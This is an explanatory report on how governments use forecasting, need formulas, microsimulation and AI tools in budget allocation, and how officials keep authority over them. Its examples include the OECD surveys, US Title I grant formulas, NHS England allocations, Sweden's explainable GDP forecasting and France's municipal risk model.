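# Data-driven decision support in public policy and budget allocation, and how officials keep authority over its recommendations

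## What budget and planning advice systems do, and who holds the decision

A decision support system is software that analyses data and presents forecasts, options or recommendations to a person who decides. Governments use these systems to help divide public money and plan what to buy with it. They include spreadsheets that add up ministries' requests, statistical models that forecast next year's tax receipts, optimisation programs that search for the cheapest set of hospital sites and, more recently, language models, which are AI systems trained on text that answer questions and draft documents. The person who decides is an accountable official, meaning the minister, legislator, mayor or senior civil servant who has legal power over the decision and must answer for it.

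Some of this software applies rules that a person wrote in advance, and some learns patterns from past data. The OECD's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Public Financial Management* (2025), a paper for senior budget officials in the organisation's mostly wealthy member countries, places both kinds on one continuum. It reports that finance ministries have mostly added the learning kind to accounting software they already ran. An official therefore probably sees AI output as an extra column on a familiar screen, and seldom as advice from a separate tool, which is partly why it can be hard to tell afterwards who decided what.

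### One budget year

Before ministries submit their budget requests, the finance ministry forecasts the economy and the resulting tax revenue to work out how much money is available. Sweden's National Financial Management Authority has built a machine-learning tool for forecasting GDP. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 review of government uses, reports that the tool outperforms Sweden's official pre-pandemic forecasts and shows how much each variable affected the result. This matters because the most accurate forecasting models tend to be the hardest to explain, and legislators need to see a forecast's assumptions to question them.

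The ministries then bid for funds, and the health ministry has to estimate what the clinics would cost to build and staff, this year and in later years. Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs uses a model for this kind of costing that simulates beneficiaries' finances over their lifetimes. The model estimates yearly spending per person and the average number of years on benefits, and the department uses these figures in its budget estimates.

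The finance ministry's analysts review the bids. They check the sums, look for another programme that already pays for the same thing, and ask whether the bidding ministry managed to spend last year's money. Much of this is searching and matching, and the newest projects in Korea and Russia concentrate on this work.

Next the cabinet settles its budget proposal, and ministers bargain over funding for clinics, schools and roads. Software plays little part in these negotiations, though the United Arab Emirates now has a Cabinet AI Advisor. More often, software helps ministers prepare. The OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026) gives the example of Britain's Parlex, which finds what members of parliament have said on a subject so that a minister can anticipate objections.

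The legislature then passes appropriations, which give legal permission to spend a stated sum for a stated purpose. Until that vote, the clinics remain a proposal, whatever any minister or model has recommended. Legislators often work from the government's forecasts, so many countries have an independent fiscal institution, a public body that checks those forecasts.

At the spending stage, France's tax agency uses one AI tool to choose which payment requests its controllers examine and another to identify municipalities heading for financial trouble. At the audit stage, Brazil's Alice system scans public procurement for signs of fraud, error and waste. In 2023 it analysed nearly 191,000 purchases and triggered 203 audits, on contracts worth the equivalent of €4.15 billion. Audit findings can then be used in arguments over next year's budget bids.

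### Describing, predicting and prescribing

A descriptive system reports present or past conditions, such as how many people live more than an hour from a doctor or what each district spent last year. A predictive system estimates what will happen, such as the number of patients in 2030. A prescriptive system suggests what to do, such as opening seven clinics in seven named towns at a stated cost.

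Officials can check a description against the records and a prediction against the eventual outcome, but they can judge whether a prescription was right only after someone has said what counts as a good result. An optimisation program needs that definition in an exact form, called the objective function, which is the quantity its users instruct it to maximise or minimise. Changing the objective can change the recommendation even when the data stay the same. A program choosing sites for clinics will pick market towns, where patients live close together, if it is told to maximise patients treated per million spent, but it will pick the remotest valleys if it is told to minimise the longest journey to a doctor.

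Predictions can also limit a budget before ministers debate it. If a government expects revenue of 500 billion, a forecast one per cent lower leaves ministers 5 billion less to allocate. The French warning system for municipalities has a similar but smaller effect. The tax agency trained the model on four years of data to predict the fifth. In a 2022 trial on 2,500 municipalities, the model flagged about 40 per cent of them. The agency's older algorithm had missed about 17 per cent of those, so the change of model added roughly 170 towns to the list. The OECD reports how many towns were added but not how many later ran into trouble, so it is unclear whether they belonged there. Flagged towns receive only financial advice and help with corrective measures, but if a grant were tied to the same score, the prediction would come close to deciding who gets paid.

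### Where a recommendation ends and a decision begins

At least in law, the distinction between a recommendation and a decision is clear. A recommendation has no legal force, so a health minister can reject a system's plan for seven clinics. A decision is an act by someone with the power to bind the state, such as a signature, a vote or an order to pay. The law also limits how far that person may delegate this power.

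In practice, software can settle a matter without recommending anything. The French tool selects payment requests for officials to examine. The rest pass that control unexamined, so the judgement that mattered for them was the choice of selection rule. *Harnessing Emerging Digital Technologies toward a New Frontier of Public Financial Management* (Pattanayak, Rivero del Paso and colleagues, 2026), a technical note from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), describes a similar prototype at Georgia's finance ministry. Treasury payments in its green channel go through automatically while 42 machine-learning models look for anomalies, and high-risk payments go to a red channel for closer scrutiny. This may be acceptable, since nobody could inspect every invoice. But the accountable official should know that, for payments in the green channel, they have decided only on the sorting rule.

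Language models can draft fiscal reports, but the OECD found that finance ministries are cautious about using them this way. The OECD suggested that ministries may worry about accuracy, legal compliance, and who is responsible for a text that auditors and lawmakers rely on.

### Dividing money is unlike judging a claim

Much of the public argument about government algorithms concerns decisions about individuals. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2016, tried to recover overpaid welfare. Without using AI, it compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the tax office's annual figure, averaged over the year. Suppose a woman earned 26,000 dollars in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months while earning nothing. Spread over 26 fortnights, her income comes to 1,000 dollars a fortnight, even for the months when she truthfully reported zero. The system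 would treat the difference as undeclared income and send her a debt notice without a person checking it first. According to the OECD, the scheme issued 470,000 incorrect notices, worth €775 million.

Robodebt did great harm, but someone could show that it was wrong. The woman's payslips recorded what she had earned, and she knew she could contest the notice. When money is divided among groups, no such record shows which division is correct, and the people who get less may not know they have anything to contest. For example, 100 million for clinics might be divided between two regions, where the north has 60 per cent of the people and the south has 55 per cent of the people over 75. The north gets 60 million if the money is divided by population and 45 million if it is divided by the number of people over 75, so the choice of measure determines which region gets 15 million.

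The people who lose out are also hard to identify, because nobody receives a refusal letter when a clinic isn't built. Someone in the north who would have been diagnosed a year earlier if it had been built will never learn that the choice of measure made the difference, and has nothing to appeal against.

The contrast has exceptions. A formula can contain a correctable error, such as a wrong population count, and officials who handle benefit claims use judgement in hard cases. Still, the usual protections for a claimant (notice, correction of the record, appeal) are of little use in checking an allocation. Whoever checks one has to ask who in government chose that measure of need, and why.

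### What finance ministries use now

The OECD found in its 2025 review that finance ministries prioritise automating tasks and making predictions over prescription. It judged that systematic use of prescriptive AI could change the roles of everyone in the budget process, including oversight bodies. Delphine Moretti, who drafted the OECD's paper for budget officials that year, wrote in a footnote that academic research suggests AI could help target spending at several objectives that people see as conflicting, but that no actual use had been found.

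Newer figures show little growth in the use of AI for policymaking. In the OECD's 2026 outlook, 13 of 36 countries (36 per cent) use AI to support policymaking, compared with 11 of 33 (33 per cent) two years earlier. Over the same period, the share using it for internal processes rose from 70 to 86 per cent, or 31 of 36 countries. The OECD's explanation is that policy involves higher stakes and more contestable judgements than sorting documents does, and often needs more complex data. The survey covers whole governments, though, and its answers describe 2023 and 2024, which makes them old for this field. Figures for budget departments alone are older still. Pattanayak and colleagues report that about 23 per cent of budget and accounting departments in OECD countries were using AI or process automation in 2022, and that a majority were considering it.

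More recent evidence comes mainly from interviews and officials' own accounts. Global Government Forum's *Future of the finance ministry* (2026) draws on conversations with ten senior finance officials from countries including Singapore, Estonia and Argentina. All their ministries had at least begun to experiment with AI, mostly for generic office work such as minutes, summaries and presentations, and even the most digitally ambitious were still at the pilot stage. One government is developing a "Budget Bot" that brings together historical data to improve fiscal advice. Microsoft, which sells AI to governments, was the study's knowledge partner, so these reports of limited use are, if anything, easier to believe.

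The IMF (2026) wrote in June that governments increasingly use AI to forecast revenue and cash flow, while some countries are experimenting with AI-assisted budgeting. OECD slides from October 2025, on the site of PEMPAL (2025), a network of public finance officials, show possible applications in virtually every area of public finance but actual ones in a few. Pattanayak and colleagues imagine AI agents that validate budget data and handle approvals, and they expect such a radical overhaul to take 10 to 20 years in most countries.

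Korea has one of the larger systems in daily operation. Its government launched dBrain+ in 2022 as a single system for managing national finances, including budgets, funds, debt and programme evaluation. It connects with 63 systems at 46 institutions, among them the tax service, the procurement service and the central bank. Much of what it does is keep an up-to-date record of the state's finances. It also has AI modules that analyse economic and fiscal data in real time, warn of risks, and give officials numerical indicators to use in spending decisions. The OECD describes no function that proposes how much a ministry should receive. In June 2026 Korea's Ministry of Planning and Budget announced that it was also bringing AI into the preparation and execution of the budget, including searches for similar or duplicate projects and analysis of how budgeted amounts have changed, as 김범주 (2026)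 reported in *예산자료 검색·통계 분석 자동화…기획처 'AI 업무혁신' 시동*.

Little is known about whether these systems have improved budgets. The OECD calls assessments of results in public finance anecdotal, and in its 2026 outlook only 10 of 36 countries report measuring any effect of AI in government.

Russia's finance ministry is testing AI on work closer to the allocation itself. Olga Borisova, who teaches at the government's Financial University, described three pilots to Голубничая (2026), in *От тестов к практике*. One uses an AI agent for the first check of ministries' applications for purpose-specific spending lines in the federal budget, while a specialist keeps the right to decide unusual cases. Another, run with university researchers, tests revenue-forecasting models whose logic people can follow from cause to forecast. The third will use software to check requests for additional money for duplicated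 measures, compare proposals with existing measures, and review each measure's history.

Accounts differ on how far this has progressed. On 1 October 2026, *Минфин планирует использовать ИИ для прогноза доходов госбюджета* in Ведомости reported that AI revenue forecasting was still a plan in an official budget-policy document for 2027 to 2029. A month later, Deputy Finance Minister Nikolai Begchin said that AI was already used to review applications and forecast revenue, according to Эксперт's *Антон Силуанов*. Borisova spoke of tests. Those two uses appear to be running as pilots, and the search for duplicates appears to be mostly still to come. None of these accounts gives an error rate.

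The minister, Anton Siluanov, wants AI in full use across the ministry's main work by the next budget cycle. Век's *Силуанов обсудил со Сбером и Яндексом внедрение ИИ в работу Минфина* (2026) reports that he told a strategy session with the bank Sber and the technology company Yandex that AI should provide a second opinion as well as assistance. For AI to give a second opinion, an official must form one before seeing the software's. In the pilot on spending lines, however, the software checks each application first, and the specialist then decides the cases that fall outside the standard. According to Borisova, the ministry is still drafting the rules on who is responsible for decisions made with AI.

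## Turning population data into a measure of need

A need formula divides money among places or groups according to measured characteristics, such as how many poor children live in each school district. Most of these formulas are simple enough to work out on paper, but their inputs usually come from statistical models. An official who accepts the resulting allocations also accepts the choices built into those models.

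Building a formula means choosing a measurable proxy for need, estimating it for every place, weighting each component, and adding floors, caps and thresholds. All four steps appear in Title I, the US federal programme that pays for extra teaching in schools with many poor children. Its budget for 2026 is $18.4 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Determining Grants Under Title I-A of the Elementary and Secondary Education Act* (2026).

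### Choosing what stands for need

Title I's formulas count children aged 5 to 17 who live in poor families, in foster homes or in institutions for neglected or delinquent children, plus some whose families receive cash assistance. Children from poor families made up 97 per cent of the total in 2025, so in practice the formulas use poverty to measure educational need. They do not count low achievement, although Title I pays for help for low-achieving pupils, among others. Using poverty this way is reasonable, but for England's schools the Department for Education (2025) counts low prior attainment separately, alongside two measures of deprivation, free school meals and an index of low income in the neighbourhood.

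Health planners have a harder problem, because nobody keeps a register of how ill people are. Insurers and hospitals have billing records, so they often use spending to measure sickness. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial program that used spending to pick patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The program gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital in the study automatically put forward patients with the top 3 per cent of scores. The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their medical records. Black patients at the cut-off had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

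The program did not use race, and it predicted spending accurately, since Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggest several reasons, including poverty, transport and distrust of doctors. Because the scores were based on predicted spending, they made Black patients look healthier than they were.

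In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the gap closed, which raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation relied on patients' actual illnesses, which can't be known in advance, so the result shows the size of the gap better than it shows what an improved program would achieve. To estimate that, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, each to predict a different outcome. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21 per cent when it predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted active chronic conditions.

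The manufacturer found the same bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Replacing cost with an index that combined cost and health cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 per cent. Human review had reduced the bias much less. Although doctors could weigh the scores against other information, 19.2 per cent of the patients who enrolled were Black, only slightly more than the 18.3 per cent in a simulation that picked patients at random within each score band.

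England's health service also starts from people's past use of care. NHS England's *Technical guide to allocation formulae and convergence for 2026/27 allocations* (2025) explains how the service divides money among integrated care boards, the bodies that plan and buy local care. For hospital care, analysts calculated the cost of treating each person registered with a family doctor in 2018/19 and looked for characteristics that predicted it. Earlier diagnoses and age were the strongest predictors.

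On its own, this method would have the same flaw as the American program, because people who can't get to a hospital cost the health service little. NHS England makes two corrections. Its models include the supply of care, such as travel times and numbers of beds, but analysts set supply to the national average when they calculate each area's need, so an area doesn't lose money because it has few beds. The formula also adjusts for unmet need and health inequalities, based on avoidable deaths, to account for people who go without care for other reasons.

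### Estimating need for small places

Once Congress has chosen child poverty as the measure of need, someone has to estimate it for every school district. The United States has never had a complete census of income and poverty by district, and a national survey may reach only a handful of poor families in a small district. Small-area estimation addresses this problem by combining the limited local survey data with other records.

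The Census Bureau starts with counties. For each one it has a survey estimate, and it also makes a prediction from tax returns, the number of people receiving food aid, the population and an earlier census, as the National Academies' *Using American Community Survey Data to Expand Access to the School Meals Programs* (2012) describes. The bureau then takes a weighted average of the two:

estimate = w × survey + (1 − w) × prediction

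Here w is between 0 and 1 and is larger where the survey is more reliable. Suppose a small survey puts child poverty in a county at 30 per cent, and the prediction from other records is 20 per cent. If w is 0.25, the estimate is 22.5 per cent. The National Academies call this an effective trade-off between two kinds of error. A survey can happen to sample households that don't represent the county, and a prediction can be wrong about an unusual county.

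The Census Bureau's *2010 - 2024 Overview of School District Estimates* explains that the bureau next estimates a poverty rate for each school district, or each part of a district that crosses a county line, from tax returns it can match to the area. It uses five years of survey data to help place the remaining returns. It then multiplies the rate by the number of children and adjusts the results to add up to the county's total. This adjustment keeps the figures consistent, but if the county total is right, an undercount in one district causes an overcount in others in the county.

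Estimates for school districts can have large errors, especially for small districts. The Census Bureau's *Quantifying Relative Error in the School District Estimates* reports a typical error of 15 per cent of the estimate for districts with more than 65,000 people, which gives a 90 per cent range of about 25 per cent either way. For districts with fewer than 2,500 people, the typical error is 67 per cent, and the range includes zero. These figures describe the method the bureau used for 2009. It has since replaced survey data from 2000 with newer data, and advises treating the old errors as an approximate upper bound.

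Where a government has no recent census or income records, satellite and phone data can fill part of the gap. Togo was in this position in 2020, when it began paying emergency cash to people who had lost work in the pandemic. In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe how they helped the government extend the scheme to the rural poor. A machine-learning model had used satellite images to estimate wealth in squares 2.4 kilometres across. The researchers averaged these estimates over each of the country's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas, and the government chose to pay people in the 100 poorest cantons.

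It had enough money for only 29 per cent of the people there. To choose among them, the researchers surveyed thousands of phone subscribers about their living conditions and trained a second model to predict poverty from records of phone use. They tested this model on 8,915 subscribers, and it missed 53 per cent of the people it should have reached. Choosing whole districts would have missed 61 per cent, choosing whole cantons 67 per cent, and using the scheme's original rule, which favoured informal occupations, 78 per cent.

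Phone data identified the poorest better than the alternatives Togo had, but still missed more than half of them. The test's measure of poverty was itself an estimate from a short list of household characteristics, which explained about 48 per cent of the variation in consumption. When the researchers simulated a national programme using a full household survey, the phone model missed 50 per cent of the poorest, while a conventional score calculated from household characteristics missed 37 per cent. Togo had no register from which to calculate such a score, but a country that has one should probably use it. The phone model also became less accurate over time. When the model or the phone records were about 18 months old, the share of payments reaching the right people fell by 10 to 14 per cent, which nearly eliminated the gain over selecting recipients by area.

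### Weights, floors and thresholds

The US Department of Education calculates each district's grant by multiplying its number of counted children by 40 per cent of what the state spends per pupil, subject to a minimum and a maximum. In a Congressional Research Service example where national spending is $10,000 per pupil, those limits are $3,200 and $4,800 per child in three of the programme's four formulas. For a state that spends $14,000 per pupil, the maximum reduces the amount per child from $5,600 to $4,800. The department then scales all the grants down to fit the money that Congress has appropriated.

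The floor and the cap narrow the differences between states, but a poor child can still bring in 50 percent more money in one state than in another. A legislator might defend that gap as an allowance for higher costs or attack it as a bonus for states that can afford to spend more, and better data on poverty won't settle the disagreement.

Two of the four formulas also give each child more weight in districts where poor children are numerous or make up a large share of all children. These weights work much like the welfare weights in optimisation programs, which set how much a benefit to one group counts relative to the same benefit to another. Congress decides each year how much money goes through each formula. In 2025 it put about 35 per cent through the basic formula, 7 per cent through one for districts with concentrated poverty, and 29 per cent through each of the two weighted formulas,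 according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 State Grants Under Title I-A* (2026). Changing these shares would move money between districts even if no family's income changed.

Districts must meet thresholds to qualify for grants. For a basic grant, a district needs at least ten counted children, and they must make up more than 2 per cent of its school-age population. For a concentration grant, it needs more than 6,500 counted children or a share above 15 per cent. Floors also protect districts from sudden cuts. If the appropriation is large enough, a district keeps at least 85, 90 or 95 per cent of last year's grant, with higher rates for districts with more poverty.

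NHS England weights the components of need mostly by spending. In the main formula, hospital and other acute care makes up 60 per cent of measured need, mental health 14 per cent and community services 11.4 per cent. Prescribing, maternity and some primary care make up the rest. These measures get 89.8 per cent of the final weight, and the adjustment for unmet need gets 10.2 per cent.

The adjustment's 10.2 per cent weight is a judgement. The formula is recommended by an independent committee of academics, doctors and managers, which endorsed avoidable deaths as the best available indicator but could not say from the evidence how much money the adjustment should move. NHS England gives the adjustment a weight of 15 per cent in the formula for family doctors and 5 per cent in the one for specialised services, because it judges that these services differ in how much they can do about unmet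 need. For example, an area might have 2 per cent of the country's need as measured by past use and 3 per cent as measured by avoidable deaths. Its combined share would be 2.05 per cent with a 5 per cent weight, 2.10 per cent with a 10.2 per cent weight and 2.15 per cent with a 15 per cent weight. On a budget of 100 billion, the difference between the lowest and highest shares would be 100 million a year for that area.

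The formula then produces only a target. NHS England decides how quickly each area moves from its present funding towards that target, and this is outside the committee's remit. The division of labour seems sound to me in one respect at least

, since anyone who objects can tell which choices rest on research and which are NHS England's own.

### What a miscount costs

Suppose three districts, Alder, Birch and Cedar, share $12 million in proportion to their numbers of poor children. Alder has 5,000, Birch has 4,500 and Cedar has 2,500, so each district should receive $1,000 per child, or $2.5 million for Cedar. If the official estimate for Cedar is only 2,000, the total falls to 11,500 and Cedar receives $2.09 million, about 17 per cent less than it should. Alder gains roughly $217,000 and Birch $196,000 although their own numbers have not changed, and neither has a reason to object to the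 error.

Thresholds and floors complicate the effect of an undercount. If Cedar has 16,000 school-age children, its true poverty rate is 15.6 per cent, high enough for a concentration grant under Title I. The undercount lowers the rate to 12.5 per cent, so Cedar no longer qualifies, although the rules would reduce the loss for four years. A floor at 85 per cent of last year's $2.5 million would raise Cedar's payment slightly, to $2.125 million. But the same floor would also protect a district that received too much last year because of an overcount.

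In *Policy Impacts of Statistical Uncertainty and Privacy*, Steed, Liu and colleagues (2022) estimated how much funding school districts lose across Title I because of errors in the poverty estimates. They used the Census Bureau's error figures to generate 1,000 alternative sets of counts from the official estimates, then ran the grant formula on each set. On average, the districts that lost money lost a combined $1.06 billion. The losses hit marginalised groups particularly hard.

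Steed and colleagues also tested how much privacy protection would add to the loss. The Census Bureau adds random numbers, or noise, to some of its statistics so that nobody can work out whether a particular person is in them. It first applied this method, called differential privacy, to census data with the 2020 count, and users worried about its effect on funding. When the researchers added this kind of noise to the poverty estimates, the loss rose about 5 per cent, to $1.11 billion. Most of that loss came from errors already in the data, such as wrong answers and missing responses.

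In *Technical Comment on "Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy"* (2023), Cui, Gong and colleagues objected that the simulation scattered possible counts evenly around each published figure. When a district's published poverty rate is unusually high, part of that is probably chance, so the true rate is more likely to be lower than higher. They therefore pulled the estimates towards a common baseline before simulating. One version of this adjustment left the loss at $1.06 billion, and another raised it to $2.39 billion. In *Response to comment on "Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy"* (2023), Steed and colleagues called the method a valuable improvement because it measures losses against what districts would have received if the true counts were known.

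The total loss is therefore uncertain by a factor of more than two, and every version of the estimate may be too high because all of them use the bureau's upper-bound errors. The comparison with privacy noise is more reliable, because in every version the noise added between $44 million and $51 million to the loss, a small fraction of the loss from ordinary error.

Some of the loss comes from the rules, which officials can change. Steed's replication code, *Impacts of Uncertainty & Differential Privacy on Title I*, tests different floors, thresholds and multi-year averages. The researchers told Nextgov, in *Statistical Uncertainty Could be Problematic for Evidence-Based Policies, Study Finds* (2022), that averaging was one solution because it makes the data more stable. But it also means that a town whose main employer has just closed waits longer for its grant to reflect the new poverty.

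### What an official can ask for

An official about to approve an allocation can ask for each district's error range, in both children and money. If Cedar's estimate of 2,000 could be 25 per cent too high or too low and the other counts are right, its correct payment could be anywhere from $1.64 million to $2.5 million. A national average error would hide this, since the smallest districts have the largest errors. The official should also ask which districts have an error range that includes a threshold, because a small miscount there can lose a district its whole grant. Where a statistics agency plans to add noise to protect privacy, Nanayakkara and Hullman (2025) advise first simulating the effects of several noise levels.

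Error ranges don't cover people who were never in the data, so the official needs to find out separately who is missing. NHS England counts people registered with a family doctor. Its advisers considered an adjustment for those who aren't registered but did not recommend one, because there are no reliable data on how many there are in each area or what care they need. In Togo, Aiken and colleagues found that the phone model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men. But they could check this only for households with phone records, and in rural areas 33 per cent of women had a phone, compared with 71 per cent of men. A more accurate model also would not have helped people who did not register for the payments. Only about 40 per cent of eligible people tried to register, and 28 per cent of attempts failed.

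The official can also ask how the shares would change under another reasonable measure. Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar have 6,000, 4,500 and 4,500 children who qualify for free school meals. Dividing the $12 million in proportion to these counts would give Cedar $3.6 million, which is $1.1 million more than it would get from a perfect count of poor children. In this case the choice of measure matters more than twice as much as the miscount did. If Cedar's share stays about the same under several sensible measures, the official can sign with some confidence. If it doesn't, the analysts should show the official the alternatives, and the official has to choose one and give a reason that people in all three districts can read.

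## Forecasting costs and building scenarios

A need formula divides money according to present conditions, but most budget decisions also depend on the future. To judge a new child benefit, ministers need to know what it would cost, and before they build a school they need to estimate how many children will live nearby in ten years. The cost of a benefit follows largely from rules the government sets, so analysts can calculate much of it. The number of children depends on births, migration and house building, which analysts can only forecast.

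### Calculating a reform household by household

Microsimulation means applying tax, benefit or service rules to records of individual households and adding up the results. EUROMOD, which the European Commission maintains with national teams, does this for every EU country, using records from a European survey of incomes and living conditions. *Exploring EUROMOD* calls the model a "sophisticated calculator". For each household in the sample, it works out the tax owed, the benefits due and the income left over. Anyone can download the software and the coded rules, according to the European Commission's *Access step-by-step*, but researchers must apply for the household records.

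In an invented example, a country pays families 1,000 a year for each child, whatever they earn. The government proposes to raise this to 1,500 and to stop paying families with incomes above 50,000. A survey covers four households, each representing a number of similar ones. The analyst calculates each household's payment under the old and new rules, takes the difference, and multiplies it by the number of households that one represents.

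| Household | Income | Children | Households it represents | Benefit now | Benefit after reform | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12,000 | 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | +1 million |
| B | 30,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 | +1 million |
| C | 30,000 | 0 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 51,000 | 2 | 500 | 2,000 | 0 | −1 million |

The reform costs 1 million a year. Three thousand households gain, 500 lose and the rest see no change. A single run gives the cost and shows who gains or loses, because the program calculates each household's change before adding up the totals. Real models do the same with thousands of records and with rules that affect one another, as when a higher child benefit reduces a family's housing allowance.

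The accuracy of a microsimulation estimate depends on the survey behind it. PolicyEngine, which publishes open microsimulation software, points out that people underreport their incomes in the main US household survey, especially people with high incomes. The tax authority's file has accurate incomes but too little information about who lives with whom. PolicyEngine therefore uses other data to fill in what the survey records lack, then reweights the records, changing how many households each one represents until the totals come close to official ones. Society in Silico's *The Society View* credits reweighting with making budget estimates more reliable.

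Reweighting can matter as much as the reform's design. If tax records showed that the invented country had 1,000 households like D instead of 500, the saving from that group would double to 2 million and the reform would have no net cost, even though its rules had not changed. The whole saving in this example depends on a single survey record, and real models have the same problem whenever someone asks for results for a small group, such as lone parents in one region.

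Open models let a reform's opponents rerun the calculation, but a legislature still needs one estimate that counts under its budget rules. The Congressional Research Service's *A Comparison of Two Open-Source Tax Microsimulation Models* (2026) explains that the service has begun using two such models to help congressional offices early in the drafting of tax law. The service's estimates have no official standing, and the Joint Committee on Taxation produces the official revenue estimates for Congress.

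The child benefit calculation is static, meaning it assumes everyone keeps working, saving and claiming as before. EUROMOD is also static, but the University of Essex, which develops the software with the Commission, says users can link it to models of behaviour or the wider economy.

### Sweden's explainable forecast

Forecasters look for patterns in past data because next year's GDP can't be calculated from fixed rules. Sweden's National Financial Management Authority wanted the accuracy of machine learning while still being able to see what drives each forecast. Boström, Höglund and colleagues (2020) describe the method behind its tool in *Explaining Multivariate Time Series Forecasts*. They used 104 quarters of data, from 1993 to 2018, on 68 variables, including unemployment, exchange rates, redundancy notices and new car purchases. For each forecast, they trained a new model only on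 earlier quarters.

When the model forecast the level of GDP one quarter ahead, its typical error was about 38 billion kronor. When it forecast the percentage change instead, the error fell to about 20 billion. A model of this type combines outcomes from its training data, so it has difficulty producing a GDP figure higher than any in that data, whereas growth rates stay within the range of past values. Four quarters ahead, the gap was much smaller, at 36 billion against 33 billion.

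The explanation comes from a simple comparison:

effect of a variable = forecast − average forecast when that variable takes its past values

Suppose the model forecasts growth of 2 per cent. The analyst replaces today's unemployment figure with each past figure, keeps the other inputs the same, and reruns the model each time. If the average of those forecasts is 1.4 per cent, today's unemployment figure adds 0.6 percentage points to the forecast.

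How much a variable appears to influence a forecast depends on which part of its past it is compared with. Boström and colleagues first compared each variable with its whole history, then with only the latest 12 quarters. In the second comparison, the influence of the krona's exchange rate with the dollar began to rise significantly before 2010, and an apparent effect of exports in 2014 disappeared. The forecasts were the same in both cases. An official who reads that exports are driving a forecast should ask which period the analysts compared them with.

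Such an explanation describes how the model uses a number, but it is also easy to mistake for an account of how the economy works. Redundancy notices, for example, may help to predict a fall in GDP, but a minister could not prevent the fall by banning them.

There is also evidence from outside the agency that these methods forecast well. Den Reijer, Stockhammar and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based forecasting in Sweden*, tested random forests and neural networks on 120 Swedish variables for the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank. The bank's *Better forecasting with AI-based models* reports that these methods outperformed traditional models on both GDP and inflation. But officials can't tell from a good average record how a model will perform in a shock unlike anything in its data, and the agency's comparison covers only forecasts made before the pandemic.

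Data revisions make a forecasting model's past accuracy harder to judge. Statistics Sweden constantly revises GDP, and a general revision can reach back 25 years. A model trained on revised figures has better information than forecasters had at the time. *Explainable Machine Learning for Macroeconomic and Financial Nowcasting* (2025) therefore recommends keeping track of each version of the data. It also treats measures of uncertainty as essential to a forecast that officials will act on.

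By late 2023 the Swedish agency had taken its first steps towards using the tool in ordinary forecasting. In OECD OPSI's *Forecasting GDP with Explainable AI*, a project description on an OECD website, the agency names accountability as its main challenge, because someone has to answer for a wrong forecast. The explanations help that person question a forecast, but they don't determine who is accountable. The OECD reports that governments are for now focusing on using AI to improve human modelling and test assumptions.

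### Costing a lifetime of support in Australia

Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs (DVA) has to estimate costs that run for decades. It uses a lifetime model called the Priority Investment Approach—Veterans, which the OECD describes as an AI-powered actuarial model. The OECD reports that the department also uses the model's results to group beneficiaries and evaluate policies.

These models are sensitive to how long people stay on a benefit. If a veteran's benefit costs 30,000 dollars a year and the veteran has a 10 per cent chance of leaving it each year, the expected stay is ten years and the expected cost is 300,000 dollars. If the chance of leaving is 12.5 per cent, the expected stay falls to eight years and the expected cost to 240,000 dollars. Changing one estimate by 2.5 percentage points lowers the expected cost by a fifth, and the change would be easy to miss in a table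 of assumptions.

An agency that has an advanced model may still produce some budget figures without it. DVA's June 2022 draft, *Demand Driven Funding Model (DDFM) demand assumptions using simple extrapolation*, states that the department had no sophisticated model for forecasting claims and had extended past trends instead. It also states that the funding model was not designed to predict claims and that the numbers in it were input assumptions. This sensible warning can easily get lost when a colleague copies the numbers into a budget paper.

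Past trends have since become a poorer guide. Annual spending on veterans rose by 5 billion dollars in four years to reach 15 billion in 2025/26, and AAP's *Compensation payments for veterans grow by billions* attributes part of the rise to clearing a backlog of 42,000 claims. Extending that trend would treat some of the backlog as new demand. The law then changed, and DVA's *Executive summary December 2025* (2026) notes that two of the older compensation schemes would close to new claims from 1 July 2026. A forecast that extended their past claim numbers would therefore include claims that nobody can make.

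Auditors can check whether anyone is responsible for catching such changes. In June 2026 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported on the model behind the health budget for American veterans, which the government estimated at $149.5 billion for 2025. The Department of Veterans Affairs runs the model with an actuarial consultant. GAO made five recommendations, including formal processes for telling the consultant about weaknesses in the department's data and for adding new data to the model.

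### Counting France's false alarms

France had a warning list for municipalities long before its tax agency tried machine learning. *Amendement n° II-3066* (Berger, Gouffier Valente and colleagues, 2024), a proposed change to the 2025 budget, gives the list's four main criteria: how far a municipality can finance itself, how much of its spending is hard to cut, how much debt it has, and how heavily it already draws on its tax base. The newer machine-learning model also groups municipalities with similar finances, without anyone defining the groups in advance.

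In its 2022 trial, the new model flagged roughly 1,000 of 2,500 municipalities, including about 170 that the earlier algorithm had missed. The OECD adds that around 35 per cent of municipalities had temporary difficulties, but it is unclear whether this is a share of those flagged or of all 2,500. The OECD does not report how many flagged municipalities would have been fine without help, or how many in real trouble the model failed to flag.

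Without those figures, the trial's results could come from either a poor model or a good one. Suppose 250 of the 2,500 towns were heading for trouble and the model flagged 200 of them. Then 800 of its 1,000 flags were false alarms. If 875 towns were heading for trouble and it flagged 800 of them, only 200 flags were false alarms. The model flags 1,000 towns in both cases, so visits to the 170 that the earlier algorithm missed could help those towns in time or be wasted. To find out which, the tax agency would have to follow both the flagged and the unflagged towns and publish what happened to them.

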